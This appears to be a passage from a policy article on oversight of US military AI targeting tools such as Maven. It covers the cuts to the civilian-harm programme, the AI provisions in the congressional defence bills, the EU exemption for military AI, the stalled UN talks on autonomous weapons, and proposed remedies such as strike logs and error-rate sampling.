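The civilian-harm programme began in 2022, after the 2021 Kabul strike. Its staff mapped where civilians lived, helped update no-strike lists and studied what went wrong in earlier strikes. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, and the Pentagon then refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. The programme's main centre still exists on paper because closing it requires approval from Congress. A former adviser mentioned a budget of $7 million, about the price of a few Tomahawk missiles.

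Critics of the programme argued that the law of war and targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. But those procedures existed at Minab and didn't protect the school. The argument about a chilling effect is more plausible, though ProPublica reports that General Dan Caine told the Senate in writing, before taking up his current post, that commanders saw benefits from the programme.

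Former staff believe the programme would have reduced civilian deaths in Iran. They are probably right in general, but it is less certain that they would have saved the school, because the no-strike list was already out of date while they were working on it.

Trump fired the inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but didn't reinstate them. Hegseth has since said that complainers had "weaponized" the inspection process, and ordered an overhaul. The Pentagon inspector general's office still operates, and took part in the February 2026 evaluation of Maven at the NGA. But the office is a weaker check if its head could be fired over an unwelcome finding.

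Pentagon officials mostly defend their wider changes by citing the speed of the threat. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving enemy. That is a good reason to buy drone defences quickly, but it has little to do with advisers who update a list of schools in peacetime.

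### What Congress has done

Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Almost any use of Maven would fit that statement because, as CNN points out, the law makes commanders responsible for strikes without explicitly limiting where in the kill chain they can use AI.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 included nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many were meant to speed up adoption. Others required policy for governing AI and created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to write it.

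After the Iran war, some lawmakers wanted more oversight. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rule that requires only approval would not address that concern.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved stronger rules on 10 June, as part of its 2027 defence bill. They would write the directive's review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop the systems. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a new repository would record failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. It also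 urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. DOT&E would become responsible for checking these systems, while the Pentagon wants to cut the office's budget again.

The House bill leaves more of the details to the Pentagon, but it clearly covers software that recommends targets. The best law would combine the House bill's coverage with the duties the Senate version imposes.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers, but its announcement didn't mention AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft of the bill from the same day, includes a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Congress still had to vote on the text, so none of these rules was yet in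 force.

### Legal reviews, summits and the EU's exemption

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The United States never joined that treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A reviewer might ask whether a drone can distinguish a tank from a bus well enough to be used lawfully near a town.

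These reviews suit bombs better than software. A bomb stays the same for decades, but engineers may retrain a detector every few weeks, and the new version can make mistakes that the reviewed one did not. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. It is also debatable whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare", so countries can reasonably differ on whether to review it.

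The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A European company can therefore face stricter rules for hiring software than for military targeting software. The act doesn't cover Poland's version of Maven or France's Arcadia. If a police force later used the same software to fight crime, the act would apply to that use.

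Governments have also held three summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026. The summits are broader than the UN talks because they cover decision-support software as well as weapons. But their declarations aren't binding, and only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the one issued there, with the United States and China among those that did not.

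### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority of countries wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 countries on their side. JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one, so there may be fewer firm supporters.

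The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough and raised procedural objections. China has supported a ban in the past, but with a definition so narrow that few weapons would meet it.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2 a.m. on the last night, 21 November, the draft still called on countries to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. A group of experts has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and only then will countries decide whether it should be binding.

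Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". It is some progress, because the experts must now produce a text by a set date. But the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Russia and the United States can still veto the result.

The law of war already covers autonomous weapons, as opponents of a new treaty argue. An army breaks that law if it releases a drone that can't tell soldiers from civilians in a populated area. But the law doesn't specify how well a drone must perform in tests or what records its users must keep. A treaty could set both requirements.

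A more serious objection is that nobody could verify a ban, because a software update could remove the step requiring a pilot's approval. Even an unverifiable treaty would give governments a shared standard and make some of them reluctant to buy such weapons openly.

Governments also disagree on the standard itself. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 countries called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British policy uses the first, stronger phrase but explains it as "context-appropriate human involvement", which could be almost as vague as the American wording.

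Løvold thinks countries that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions both came from talks outside the convention in which no single country had a veto. The United States and Russia have not joined either treaty.

Even a strong treaty would probably not have covered the software used in Gaza and Iran, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons and a person formally approved the targets in both wars.

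### Which duties apply to which function

The table covers American forces. "None" means there is no public duty specific to AI. General rules on buying and securing software still apply, and there may be secret duties specific to AI.

| Function | Binding rule | Testing duty | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in images | None | General AI principles only | Labels on some NGA products |
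| Target nomination | Law of war and targeting rules, but not Directive 3000.09 | General AI principles only; the Pentagon promised standards for Maven in March 2026 | Staff record the target's validation, but not necessarily the software's part in it |
| Briefing | Intelligence directives, for agencies' own products | None | Analysts cite sources and explain uncertainty |
| Terminal guidance | Directive 3000.09 and legal review | Realistic tests before and after fielding | Annual report to Congress if the weapon picks its own target |
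| Nuclear warning | None; US law only states a policy | None | None |

Testing requirements are stricter for the last seconds of an attack than for the earlier work of deciding where the weapon goes. The government's nuclear pledges mostly concern the launch decision, so they don't close the gap in the rules for warning systems. Suppliers can restrict some uses of a language model by contract, but they can't enforce those restrictions on classified work they can't see.

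### Remedies and what they would cost

Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, argues that armed forces learn nothing from results they don't check. If nobody examines a strike on a school, staff may record the school as a destroyed naval building. Engineers might then use that record as a correct example when they train the next version of the software.

Checking all 13,000 targets struck in Iran would be a huge job, but analysts could use a random sample to estimate how many strikes hit the wrong thing. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 200 would probably give an estimate between 2% and 8%. At 40 hours per strike, 25 analysts could check the sample in eight weeks. They would sometimes be unable to tell who had been inside a building, so the true rate could be higher than they found.

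Some evidence suggests that such work helps soldiers as well as civilians. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of the missions succeeded. Better intelligence could explain both trends, but the result doesn't fit the idea that protecting civilians makes forces less effective.

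The usual argument against heavy review is that it slows decisions and people die as a result. If a launcher stays parked for 20 minutes and a review takes 30, the review amounts to a decision not to strike, and the launcher may later be used to kill people at a base. This is a strong argument against long reviews of mobile targets and incoming missiles. It doesn't apply to checks after a strike, which delay nothing, and it is weak for fixed targets chosen in advance, because there is usually time to review them.

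The minimum review should depend on the kind of target. For fixed targets, the Pentagon could require a named person to compare a recent image with the target's file. Requiring a minimum number of minutes would be a poorer rule, because an officer could let the time pass without checking anything.

The order in which a reviewer sees information also matters. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's summary of experts' proposals, includes Eli Talbert's idea of hiding the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. People in the cadet experiment likewise answered before seeing the machine's advice, and they seldom followed it when it was wrong. Hiding the score would add little time if the analyst was going to look at the evidence anyway. Talbert also proposes separating the analyst who finds a target from the commander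 who authorises the attack.

Logs take few resources to keep, and they would have helped when CENTCOM couldn't establish whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the Iraqi student. A useful log would record what the software recommended, how old its evidence was, what the reviewer saw and how long they spent on it. Investigators outside the command that ordered the strike should have access to it. The Pentagon's refusal to release its Minab findings shows how little the public may learn when the institution that holds the records also decides who reads them.

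Publishing error rates is harder, because an enemy who learned that a detector fails in snow would attack in snow. But the Pentagon could publish overall rates and give the breakdown by terrain and weather to commanders, who need it most, and to inspectors and Congress.

Crootof also wants a way to compensate civilians harmed by accident. They may get nothing even when everyone agrees that a strike was a mistake, because international law gives them no remedy unless someone broke the law. Military contractors are generally protected from liability for defective products, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses. Automatic payments would give the Pentagon a financial reason to reduce mistakes, though perhaps a small one compared with the cost of a war.

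Another proposal SoftwareSeni describes, from Craig Douglas Albert, would make funding for military AI depend on reports showing that the Pentagon had followed the rules, and would let Congress suspend the money after a violation. That would give the other remedies some force, but lawmakers would have to be willing to cut off a system that troops were using in a war. That is hard to imagine with more than 100,000 people now using Maven.
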